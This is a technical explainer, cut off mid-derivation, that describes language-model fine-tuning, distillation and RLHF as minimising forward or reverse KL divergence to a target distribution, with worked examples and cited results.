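# Language-model training methods as divergence minimisation against a target distribution

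## What does it mean to train a model toward a target distribution?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained in several stages. In a long pre-training stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Shorter stages then make it useful, and these look very different from one another. Sometimes the model copies worked examples, sometimes it imitates a stronger model, and sometimes it produces its own responses and a score determines which of them become more likely.

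Many of these methods can nevertheless be described as reducing a *divergence* between the model and a *target distribution* over responses. The target is the distribution at which the training objective reaches its optimum, provided the model can represent it. A divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero when they are the same and positive when they differ. This description is useful because the target is often simple enough to write down before training, so one can work out what a perfectly trained model would do and compare that with what real training produces.

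### Language models as distributions

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives the usual definition: for every string of tokens so far, the model supplies a probability for each possible next token, including a special end-of-sequence symbol that stops the text. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is then a product with one factor per token,

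π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

which *Large Language Models* (2026) calls the autoregressive factorisation. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the model gives 0.7 to "Paris" as the opening token, 0.9 to a full stop after it, and 0.95 to ending there. The response "Paris." has probability 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.60, and every other possible response shares the remaining 0.40. (Strictly, the product rule alone does not guarantee that the finite responses add up to one, since a model that rarely emits the end symbol could put weight on text that never stops. A cap on length removes the problem.) The prompt stays fixed in most of what follows, so the formulas drop it.

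With such a model, one can draw a response by picking tokens one at a time, and compute exactly how probable any given response is by multiplying the factors. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) mentions both operations. Not every way of specifying a distribution allows both. A dataset of written answers allows draws, but it assigns probability zero to every answer outside it, however good. A formula that multiplies a model's probability by a score lets one compare the probabilities of any two responses, but it does not let one draw from the distribution it defines, as Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) point out in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*.

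Three training methods come up repeatedly. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect prompts with good responses, often written by people, and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. The target is the distribution of responses in the dataset.

*Distillation* replaces the dataset with a second model, the teacher, which is usually larger or more capable than the student it trains. The target is the teacher's distribution over responses.

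In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to achieve a high reward r, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the *base model* π_0, the model before this stage. The target is the *tilted distribution*, which is the base model's distribution reweighted by exp(r/β) and renormalised.

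### Entropy, cross-entropy and the two KL divergences

If a distribution gives a response probability q, then −ln q measures how surprising that response is. A certain response scores 0, a coin-flip 0.69, a one-in-a-hundred response 4.6. The *entropy* of the target p is its average surprise at its own responses,

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y),

where the sum runs over all responses. It is zero if p always gives the same response and ln n if p spreads itself evenly over n of them. *Cross-entropy* keeps drawing the responses from p but measures the surprise with the probabilities of the model in training, π_θ:

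CE(p, π_θ) = −Σ p(y) ln π_θ(y).

The model can only do worse than p at predicting p's responses, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the amount by which it does worse:

KL(p || π_θ) = CE(p, π_θ) − H(p) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / π_θ(y)].

The divergence is never negative. Because ln u is at most u − 1, the sum of p(y) ln [π_θ(y)/p(y)] is at most the sum of π_θ(y) − p(y), which is at most zero. The divergence is the negative of the first sum, so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only when the two distributions match everywhere. The cross-entropy is this divergence plus H(p), which does not depend on the model's parameters, so lowering one lowers the other by the same amount. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use that identity in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* to bring pre-training and supervised fine-tuning into the same framework as the other training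 methods.

KL divergence is not symmetric. With the target in front it is the *forward KL*, KL(p || π_θ), an average over the target's samples. With the model in front it is the *reverse KL*,

KL(π_θ || p) = Σ π_θ(y) ln [π_θ(y) / p(y)],

an average over the model's samples. (The penalty in RLHF is also a KL divergence, KL(π_θ || π_0), which is how it comes to be called the *KL penalty*. It measures distance from the base model, and one should not confuse it with the divergence to the target.)

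The order of a divergence's arguments can change which model minimises it. Take a prompt with three possible responses. Responses 1 and 3 are good, and the target produces each 49% of the time; response 2 is bad, and the target produces it 2% of the time. Suppose, artificially, that the model has only two settings, candidate A, which nearly always gives response 1, and candidate B, which picks among the three at random.

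| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target p | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Candidate A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Candidate B | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Forward KL, terms for A | −0.298 | −0.018 | +1.118 | 0.80 |
| Forward KL, terms for B | +0.189 | −0.056 | +0.189 | 0.32 |
| Reverse KL, terms for A | +0.547 | +0.046 | −0.114 | 0.48 |
| Reverse KL, terms for B | −0.128 | +0.938 | −0.128 | 0.68 |

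Forward KL is lower for B (0.32) than for A (0.80), so B is the better fit by this measure. A's divergence comes mainly from response 3, which the target gives 49% of the time and A gives 5% of the time. That term is 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.05) = 1.118. The term for the bad response, response 2, doesn't add to B's divergence. It is negative, but only slightly, because it is weighted by the target's probability, 0.02. Giving the bad response raises B's divergence only indirectly, by leaving less probability for the two good responses.

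Reverse KL is lower for A (0.48) than for B (0.68). Each log ratio is now weighted by the model's probability. B gives response 2 a third of the time and the target hardly ever does, so that response adds 0.333 × ln(0.333/0.02) = 0.938 to B's divergence. A gives response 3 too little probability, but this has little effect because A rarely produces it. A's excess probability on response 1 does raise its divergence, but excess adds less on a response that is likely under the target. A's probability for response 1 is less than twice the target's, while B's for response 2 is almost seventeen times the target's.

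Both verdicts are defensible. The model that forward KL prefers gives the bad response 33% of the time. The model that reverse KL prefers gives it 5% of the time, but almost never gives one of two equally good answers. Forward KL is therefore called *mass-covering* and reverse KL *mode-seeking*. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes mass-covering to an infinite penalty. Forward KL is infinite if the model gives probability zero to something the target produces, so the model has to cover everything in the data. Reverse KL is infinite if the model ever produces something to which the target gives probability zero.

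### When the target is out of reach

Minimising reverse KL can lead to mode-seeking only when the model cannot match p exactly. If the model had a third setting equal to p, both divergences would be zero there and positive everywhere else, so minimising either one would select that setting. The two divergences would still order A and B differently, but this would no longer affect the result.

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) state the general version in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. If some setting of the parameters reproduces the target, every divergence in the broad family they study has its minimum at the target. If no setting does (*misspecification*), the best available model can depend strongly on the divergence. How strongly depends partly on how close the model can get to the target. A candidate at (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), for example, has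 a forward KL of 0.05 and a reverse KL of 0.08, both lower than the values for A and B. Go and colleagues add that divergences with the same optimum can still lead to different training paths. Different divergences give gradient descent different slopes to follow, so training that stops early or gets stuck can end in different places even when the target is reachable.

A target that is easy to state makes a good test case for how far misspecification is a real concern in networks with billions of parameters. Suppose a check marks every response as pass or fail, as a unit test does for code. The *filtered model* is the base model conditioned on its response passing the check, which leaves the relative probabilities of passing responses unchanged. If the base model gives three responses probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and only the last two pass, conditioning removes the first and divides the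 other two by their total of 0.5. The result is (0, 0.6, 0.4), where the second response is still 1.5 times as likely as the third.

We can sample from the filtered model without any training by drawing from the base model and discarding the responses that fail, which in this example takes two draws on average for each response kept. The filtered model is also arguably the natural target for such a check. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, of all the distributions that pass every time, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. In the example that divergence is 0.693, compared with 0.714 for an even split between the two passing responses and 1.204 for always giving response 2. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) accordingly proposes the filtered model as the ideal target for a model that solves problems under a verifier.

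But an ordinary language model can never match the filtered model exactly. It gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so it always gives some probability to responses that fail. By the infinity rule above, its reverse KL to the filtered model is then infinite however rarely it fails, while its forward KL stays finite. Dymetman puts this asymmetry at the centre of his account.

Those leftover slivers of probability would matter little if the model could get everything else right. The harder obstacle is what the filtered model demands token by token. By Bayes' rule, its probability for the next token is the base model's probability multiplied by

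P(pass | text so far plus this token) / P(pass | text so far).

Suppose the base model is equally likely to open a solution in two ways, and the first opening leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and the second 20%. The overall pass rate is 40%, so the filtered model chooses the first opening with probability 0.5 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.75. To reproduce that probability, a network must accurately estimate its own chance of eventual success before writing any of the solution, then update the estimate correctly at every token. This is difficult on a hard mathematics problem. Dymetman calls misspecification the typical practical regime, which seems right for targets of this sort.

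### Three separate choices

Training a model toward a target distribution means choosing, explicitly or implicitly, a target, a divergence from it to reduce, and a source of training samples.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, compare separating the target distribution from the rest of the training method to the split in statistics between modelling, which specifies the distribution of interest, and inference, which tries to approximate it. They point out that a model may behave badly after training because it closely approximated a target that failed to capture what people wanted, or because it failed to approximate a good target. More training helps in the second case but can make things worse in the first.

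People most often confuse the choice of divergence with the choice of samples. *On-policy data* are responses sampled from the model in training, and *off-policy data* come from anywhere else, such as human writers, a teacher model or an older model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, argues that where the responses come from often matters more than the algebraic form of the loss. Forward KL is an average over the target's samples and reverse KL is an average over the model's, so it is convenient to pair forward KL with off-policy data and reverse KL with on-policy data. Most methods in use do this.

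| Method | Target | Divergence | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dataset | Forward KL | Dataset (off-policy) |
| Distillation on teacher responses | Teacher | Forward KL | Teacher (off-policy) |
| On-policy distillation | Teacher | Reverse KL | Student (on-policy) |
| RLHF with a KL penalty | Tilted distribution | Reverse KL | Model in training (on-policy) |
| Distributional policy gradient | Any target with a formula | Forward KL | Model in training or a recent copy, reweighted |

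The pairing of targets with divergences also reflects what each target provides. A dataset provides samples but no useful probabilities beyond them, so of the two divergences, only forward KL works. A tilted distribution has a formula but can't be sampled directly, and reverse KL needs only the formula. A teacher model provides both samples and probabilities, which is why distillation appears in the table twice.

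The pairing is convenient but not required, as the last row shows. The distributional policy gradient, the method that Khalifa and colleagues built on, minimises forward KL without any samples from the target. It draws responses from some other distribution q and multiplies each one's contribution by p(y)/q(y), which gives more weight to responses that q produces less often than p does. In expectation this gives the same answer as sampling from p, but it can be very noisy. If candidate A from the earlier example supplies the samples, response 3 appears in one draw out of twenty on average, and each appearance counts 9.8 times. A batch of ten draws will usually not include response 3 at all, even though it makes up about half of what the target produces.

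### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a system such as a robot arm at the least cost. In the mid-2000s, Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* considered a system that moves at random between states when left alone. A controller can change the transition probabilities freely, but its total cost is the KL divergence between the changed probabilities and the original ones, plus a cost for each state the system visits. The best transition probabilities are then the original ones multiplied by exp(−v) and renormalised, where v is the cost from the next state onward. As a result, an equation that normally requires a search over actions at every state becomes linear.

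Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, extended this from single steps to whole trajectories, building on Kappen's related work of 2005. They wrote the entire cost as one KL divergence, and the optimum as the system's free behaviour multiplied by the exponential of minus the total cost, then normalised. This is the tilted distribution with β = 1, where the free behaviour is the base model and minus the cost is the reward. One of their demonstrations is to take down a tower of four blocks and rebuild it elsewhere. The problem is symmetrical, and the optimal control gives equal probability to moving the first block left or right, whereas a planner looking for a single lowest-cost plan would have no reason to keep both options.

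Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gathered this and related work under the heading of control as inference. The method attaches to each step an imaginary yes-or-no variable, "this step was optimal", which is true with probability exp(r), and then computes how likely each trajectory is given that all of these variables are true. Trajectories with lower reward become exponentially less likely. Levine notes that if the environment is random, conditioning on a good outcome also conditions on good luck, so the resulting behaviour takes excessive risks unless the derivation is modified. This problem doesn't arise when generating a single response, because once the model has picked a token, the next state is the text with that token added. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) identifies a different shortcoming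 in Levine's framing as an account of reinforcement learning, which is the problem of learning to control an unknown system.

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) give the most general version in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, which treats both perception and action as ways of bringing one joint distribution closer to a target. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. They acknowledge that KL divergence can trivially describe any trained system if one takes the system's own final behaviour as the target. A target therefore explains something only if one can specify it without first looking at the trained model.

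When Khalifa and colleagues applied this approach to language models, they specified the target before training a model to approximate it. Their target was the distribution closest to GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model) that satisfied stated constraints. For a pass-or-fail constraint, this is GPT-2's distribution restricted to the texts that pass. Their framework also allowed constraints on the whole distribution, for example that every text should be about sports and half of them should mention a female character. A reward computed on one text at a time cannot express the second requirement, because no single text can violate it.

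That seemed to leave RLHF, which its users thought of as maximising reward, outside the family. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, showed that it belongs by proving that maximising reward with a KL penalty is the same as minimising reverse KL to the tilted distribution. The broadest statement so far is the 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues, which places pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, two kinds of distillation and reinforcement learning in a single table of targets and divergences. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty fits least well, because it matches a forward-KL objective only to first order and its target, the current model conditioned on success, moves as training changes the model.

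## What target does supervised fine-tuning aim at?

Supervised fine-tuning takes N prompts x₁, …, x_N with a response yᵢ to each, and adjusts the model to lower its average surprise at those responses:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln π_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

To find the target, group the responses by prompt. Let p̂(y | x) be the fraction of the dataset's responses to prompt x that equal y. The average loss on that prompt is −Σ p̂(y | x) ln π_θ(y | x), which is a cross-entropy, so

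loss on prompt x = KL(p̂(· | x) || π_θ(· | x)) + H(p̂(· | x)).

The entropy depends only on the data, so minimising the loss minimises the forward KL from the dataset's distribution to the model's. The best possible model therefore gives each response to a prompt as often as the dataset does. If two of three annotators answer a prompt with "Paris." and the third with "It is Paris.", that model gives these responses probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and its loss equals the entropy, 0.64 nats, rather than zero.

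Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) state the same result in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, but they replace the dataset with the demonstrator, the distribution that the annotators' responses come from. Developers would usually rather match the demonstrator, but training only uses a sample of responses, which can be a very different target.

### From responses to tokens

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the loss on one response is

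−Σₜ ln π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎),

where y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before position t. Each term scores one next-token prediction. The preceding text always comes from the dataset, even where the model would have written something else. Pre-training minimises the same sum over whole documents, with no prompt. For Llama 3, an open model from Meta, that meant more than 15 trillion tokens.

In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) complain that a model trained only to continue expert text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. It is unsettled how much this matters for long responses. Zeng and colleagues cite an older analysis in which the error from imitation grows with the square of the length, and a newer one in which exact minimisation of the loss gives a guarantee that does not worsen with length. The newer result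 is unsurprising in the divergence view, because the forward KL over whole responses already adds up the errors at every token. If that total is small, the model's responses are distributed much like the data's, however long they are. But the total is harder to keep small when there are more tokens, and real training never gets it to zero.

### One right token at every position

Most fine-tuning datasets have one response per prompt. The target then gives that response probability 1 and has zero entropy, so the loss equals the forward KL. At each position the target is *one-hot*, meaning that it gives probability 1 to the token in the dataset and 0 to every other token.

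A language model computes a score for every token, then exponentiates and normalises the scores to get probabilities. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a token's score is the model's probability for that token minus the target's. Suppose the prompt again asks for the capital of France, the demonstration starts with "The", and the model's probabilities for the first token are 0.30 for "The", 0.60 for "Paris" and 0.02 for "London". The target gives "The" a probability of 1, so the derivatives are −0.70, +0.60 and +0.02. A training step raises the score of "The" and lowers the other two, but it lowers the score of "Paris" thirty times as much as that of "London", even though "Paris" is also a good way to start. Training therefore treats acceptable alternatives as errors, and the correction is larger for those the model gives higher probability.

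In practice, the one-hot target is less destructive at first than it sounds, because one set of parameters serves all prompts. If the answers to similar questions open in different ways, early training moves the model toward a mixture of those openings, much as it would if the target were the demonstrator's distribution. As training repeats the same examples, the model moves closer to the one-hot target for each. *KLOD* (2026), a paper on editing individual facts in a model, notes that the loss keeps falling as the demonstrated token's probability approaches 1, so no lower probability is enough to minimise it.

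The push on the demonstrated token is one minus the model's probability for it. The push therefore depends on how unexpected the token is, not on whether it matters, so an unfamiliar line break gets as much correction as an equally unfamiliar step in a proof. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) looked for positions where a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was confident of one token and the training data contained another. These conflicts were common in mathematics solutions written by the larger Qwen3-8B, and many fell on whitespace, line breaks and formatting symbols, along with digits and fragments of arithmetic. They were rare in solutions the small model wrote itself. Shen and colleagues go further, arguing that easy tokens account for most of the gradient. This seems wrong for individual tokens, since one the model already predicts with probability 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01, and easy tokens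 could dominate only if there were very many of them.

The fine-tuning objective does not include the base model, which is only the starting point for training. The fine-tuned model therefore stays near the base model only if training is short or its steps are small. Nothing in the loss preserves abilities that the dataset does not exercise.

### Changing the target instead of the loss

Researchers have proposed many modified losses to deal with these problems. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, suggest choosing the token-level target directly. Their general form is

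Q = γδ + (1 − γ)a,

where δ is the one-hot distribution on the dataset's token, γ is the trust placed in that token, and a is a distribution over alternatives that receives the remaining probability. Training minimises the cross-entropy to Q. Several existing methods fit the form, with λ as a strength that the developer sets:

| Method | Trust γ | Alternatives a |
|---|---|---|
| Plain supervised fine-tuning | 1 | None |
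| Label smoothing | 1 − λ | All tokens equally |
| Fine-tuning plus λ·KL(π_0 ‖ π_θ) | 1/(1 + λ) | Base model |
| Probability-weighted loss | Model's current probability for the token | Current model |
| Distillation | 0 | Teacher |

Label smoothing is the simplest case, but nobody wants the model to reach its target. With λ = 0.1, a model that matched the target exactly would pick about one token in ten at random from the whole vocabulary. If the method helps, it does so by discouraging overconfidence. Mixing in the base model gives a much more sensible target, because the redistributed probability goes to plausible continuations.

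The probability-weighted loss multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability p for that token, so low-probability tokens have less influence. Xie and colleagues find its implied target by rearranging the derivative formula. For any differentiable loss, the implied target Q is the model's probability minus the derivative, which here gives the demonstrated token a target of 2p − p². A token at 0.1 has a target of 0.19, but once the model reaches 0.19 the target is 0.34, then 0.57, and it stops rising only at 1. For a token considered alone, the weighting therefore changes how fast training proceeds but not where it ends up. Because this procedure produces a Q for any differentiable loss, fitting a method into the framework is informative mainly when Q can be written down before training.

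The pace can still matter a great deal, because training stops long before it reaches the optimum. Xie and colleagues compared these choices in ten combinations of model and dataset, together with their own method, Target-SFT, which uses the probability-weighted γ but takes its alternatives from a blend of the current model and a teacher. Four of the ten, with average accuracy in percent:

| Model and training data | Base | Plain | Probability-weighted | Distillation | Target-SFT |
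|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 14.3 | 13.0 | 24.2 | 17.8 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 14.9 | 16.7 | 32.9 | 30.8 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 22.6 | 47.4 | 38.6 | 41.9 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 48.5 | 40.4 | 47.4 | 50.2 | 52.7 |

Plain fine-tuning left two of these four models worse than it found them. Yet it beat the probability-weighted loss by almost nine points on Llama-3.1-8B. The likely reason is that a low probability is ambiguous: the token may be an arbitrary choice of wording, or it may be exactly the knowledge that the model lacks. Target-SFT had the best average in all ten combinations, but it also had a teacher, so its lead over plain fine-tuning reflects extra information as well as a better-shaped target. The lead over distillation is better evidence for the shape. (In one combination not shown here, Target-SFT and distillation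 also used less random sampling at test time than the other methods.)

*SoFT* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a target that needs no teacher. The target is the distribution q that minimises KL(q || π_0), where π_0 is the base model, while giving the demonstrated token at least a set minimum probability. If the base model gives that token less than the minimum, the target raises it to the minimum and scales all the others down in proportion. Otherwise, the target is the base model. In the example above, with a minimum of 0.7, "The" rises from 0.30 to 0.70, "Paris" falls from 0.60 to 0.26 and "London" falls from 0.02 to 0.009, so "Paris" is still thirty times as likely as "London".

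This target depends only on the data and the base model, so it stays fixed during training. On a mixture of reasoning tasks, plain fine-tuning lowered the aggregate score of Qwen2.5-7B from 62.9 to 59.5, while SoFT raised it to 65.9. Across three models, SoFT moved about a tenth as far from the base model as plain fine-tuning did. On the smallest model, SoFT had the best aggregate score of the methods compared even though it raised the probability of the demonstrated tokens the least, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that closer imitation is always better.

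### Fine-tuning on the model's own accepted responses

Developers can also change the target by changing the dataset. In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, they draw responses from the base model, discard those that fail a check, and fine-tune on the rest. For example, to train *Aryabhata* (2025), a model for Indian engineering entrance exams, developers drew four solutions to each question from an existing model and kept those with the right final answer.

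Samples from the base model that pass the filter are samples from the filtered model. Training on them with ordinary cross-entropy therefore minimises, in expectation, the forward KL from the filtered model. Both *Whatever Remains Must Be True* and *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) derive this result.

That result applies to each prompt separately. Across prompts, keeping every accepted response tilts the dataset toward easy questions. With four draws per question, a question that the model solves 90% of the time contributes 3.6 responses on average, while one that it solves 10% of the time contributes 0.4. About two thirds of questions at the 10% level contribute nothing. More draws help, but *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) gives the average number of draws per accepted response as one over the pass rate, which is a hundred draws at a 1% pass rate. The pool of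 accepted responses is also finite, and a model trained on it for long enough will fit those responses rather than the distribution they came from.

A check of only the final answer lets through bad reasoning that happens to end correctly, so the filtered model includes it. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which generates tests for programming problems, compared versions of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on different sets of 5,000 examples. The set that passed its tests gave better results than a random set or one that failed them. Even so, with the passing set, the share of new problems solved at the first attempt fell somewhat, while the share solved within five or ten attempts rose. The filtered model passes every time, so the target alone gives no reason to expect the fall.

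*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that many papers use "rejection sampling" to mean keeping the highest-scoring of n responses. That procedure has a different target from true rejection sampling, and its target depends on n.

### Is supervised fine-tuning a kind of reward learning?

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of learning a hidden reward. They start from an objective that adds two terms, a divergence between the model and the demonstrations and a penalty β·KL(π_θ || π_0). A standard duality turns the divergence into a search over reward functions. For each reward, the best model is the tilted distribution, and one can invert that relation: every model is the best one for the reward

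r(y) = β ln [π_θ(y) / π_0(y)] + constant.

They substitute this reward back in and choose total variation as the divergence. (Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions, so it is at most 1.) This gives the ordinary log-likelihood of the demonstrations plus terms they treat as constant. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning searches the same space of model–reward pairs as direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

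The implicit-reward view adds nothing to forward KL as an account of the target, because its final objective is the same log-likelihood, with the same optimum and gradients. Any model that gives positive probability to the same responses as the base model has an implicit reward, even one fine-tuned on gibberish, so having one is not evidence that the model has learned what the demonstrators valued.

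The derivation also has a gap, because its formula for total variation holds only for rewards within a bounded range, and log ratios are unbounded. Suppose the base model gives probability 10⁻²⁰ to a demonstration of about a hundred tokens, and β is 0.1. A model that always produces the demonstration has zero total variation from the data, but its penalty is 0.1 × 46 = 4.6. The base model has no penalty and a total variation of at most 1. The base model therefore has the lower starting objective, but the other model has the higher log-likelihood, so minimising the objective cannot be equivalent to maximising log-likelihood.

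Some of the practical advice still holds. Wang and colleagues observe that the base model drops out of the gradient, and recommend smaller steps to compensate. Cutting the learning rate from 2×10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ on Mistral-7B barely changed the fine-tuned model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, but it raised the length-adjusted win rate after a further stage of DPO from 15.6% to 21.5%. The forward-KL account leads to the same advice more directly, since its objective never included the base model. Their attempts to combine supervised fine-tuning with DPO are less encouraging for the unified view. When they alternated the two, each return to supervised fine-tuning erased all or nearly all of the preceding DPO stage's gain in length-adjusted win rate.

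A reward adds something to supervised fine-tuning if it restricts the model. Zeng and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning, which maximises the same likelihood as supervised fine-tuning but requires the model to be optimal for a reward that a separate network can express. If that network could express any reward, the requirement would exclude no models and the method would be equivalent to plain fine-tuning. In their experiment, two rounds of this method raised a fine-tuned Mistral-7B from 5.37 to 6.60 on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten. But the method also trains on the model's own responses, so the gain may not come from the reward.

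### When the dataset is a poor guide

A more basic objection is that the dataset is the wrong thing to match. Shen and colleagues argue that instruction data are an incomplete sample of ideal behaviour and also differ from it systematically, because they are full of filler, noise and errors. They point to LIMA, a 2023 project that got strong results from about a thousand carefully chosen examples. It would be odd for discarding most of a dataset to help if the aim were to match that dataset's distribution.

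They respond by keeping the method and changing the target. They define the ideal distribution as proportional to Φ · p_data, where Φ is a priority that is high for valuable tokens and low for worthless ones, and they multiply each token's loss by Φ. This is still forward KL minimisation, but toward a reweighted dataset, so the objection applies to the choice of target and not to the derivation.

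Reweighting changes the target less than the formula suggests. Where the data contain only one continuation, any positive Φ leaves the one-hot target unchanged and affects only how much that position counts relative to the others. Shen and colleagues also allow negative priorities, to push the model away from bad tokens, but a negative weight does not define a probability distribution, and the loss on such a token has no minimum. The main limit is that a response with zero probability in the data still has zero probability after it is multiplied by Φ, so reweighting can remove bad responses from the target but cannot add a good response that nobody wrote. To add one, the developer needs another source of responses.

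## What changes when the target is a teacher model?

Unlike a dataset, a teacher model can generate as many new responses as the developer wants and assign a probability to any response, including one the student wrote. Most of the methods below keep the target p fixed as the teacher's distribution, so they differ in the divergence they reduce, the text they train on, and the noise in their gradients.

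### Soft targets

Distillation began with classifiers. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained small networks on all the probabilities a large network gave for each example, not just the correct label. They argued that the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. A picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot, and the label "BMW" doesn't include that difference. The loss is the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities, so minimising it minimises the forward KL from the teacher.

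"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" compares networks trained to classify handwritten digits. A large network made 67 test errors, and a small one trained only on labels made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. When every 3 was removed from the distillation data, a new student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Raising its output bias for "3" reduced this to 14. The student had used the teacher's probabilities on other digits to learn most of what distinguishes a 3.

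When classifying digits, the teacher gave wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that they barely affected the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided both networks' scores by a temperature above 1 before turning them into probabilities, which flattens both distributions. A student that matches the flattened distribution exactly also matches the original, but when the student is too small to match it, the temperature changes which errors add most to the loss. For students with 300 or more units per layer, every temperature above 8 worked about equally well, but with 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best.

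Matching a teacher is more complicated for text, because a response is a sequence of predictions. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) tried two versions of distillation on machine translation. The word-level version matches the teacher's distribution over the next word at each position in existing human translations. The sequence-level version aims to match the teacher's distribution over whole translations. That requires a sum over exponentially many sentences, so they replaced the distribution with the single best translation a search procedure could find. On average, this translation accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German and English, and 2.3% for Thai and English.

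Their actual target was therefore one-hot, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and far from the teacher's distribution. Training on it still beat word-level distillation on German and roughly equalled it on Thai, probably because one good translation per sentence is easier for a small network to learn than the full range of acceptable ones.

If the developer instead samples responses from the teacher, the target really is the teacher's distribution. The forward KL over whole responses splits into one term per token,

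KL(p || π_θ) = E_{y∼p} Σₜ KL(p(· | y₍<t₎) || π_θ(· | y₍<t₎)),

where E_{y∼p} is the average over the teacher's responses. One can compute each term from the teacher's full next-token distribution, or use only the token that the teacher happened to produce and add up −ln π_θ(yₜ | y₍<t₎). Both give the same gradient on average. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text is thus distillation with sampled tokens, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, point out.

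Training on text sampled from the teacher gives noisier gradients than matching its full distribution. Suppose teacher and student both open a response with "Paris" 60% of the time and "The" 40% of the time. Matching the full distribution gives a gradient of zero for that first word. With sampled text, a response that opens with "Paris" pushes the score for "Paris" up by 0.4, and one that opens with "The" pushes it down by 0.6. These pushes cancel on average, but usually not within a single batch. However, sampled text is often all that a developer can get from a proprietary model.

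### Errors on unfamiliar prefixes

In both versions, the student practises on text that the teacher wrote. Once training is over, it has to continue its own.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analysed this mismatch for programs that copy an expert step by step, for example to steer a car in a racing game. If the learner errs with probability ε in situations that the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε errors when it acts on its own for T steps. One error can lead to a situation that the expert never gets into and the training data don't cover, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. For a response of 100 tokens and an error rate of one in a thousand, this worst case gives about 4.9 errors per response on average, compared with 0.1 if errors stayed isolated.

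Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, records the situations it reaches, asks the expert what to do in each, and retrains the learner on everything collected so far. Errors then grow only in proportion to T if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without this condition, no method avoids quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert at will. When the expert is a teacher model, a wrong step in a student's proof is recoverable if the teacher would go back and correct it, but the teacher's next-token predictions help little if it would continue from the false step.

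As with a dataset, the mismatch between the teacher's text and the student's own would be harmless if the forward KL over whole responses were small enough. The argument for training on the student's own text is therefore strongest when the student is too small, or has trained too briefly, to reach a KL that low.

### Deriving on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation brings DAgger's remedy to language models: the student writes a response and the teacher scores every token of it. The scores follow from the reverse KL,

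KL(π_θ || p) = E_{y∼π_θ} Σₜ [ln π_θ(yₜ | y₍<t₎) − ln p(yₜ | y₍<t₎)].

Minimising this is the same as maximising the expected total of

rₜ = ln p(yₜ | y₍<t₎) − ln π_θ(yₜ | y₍<t₎),

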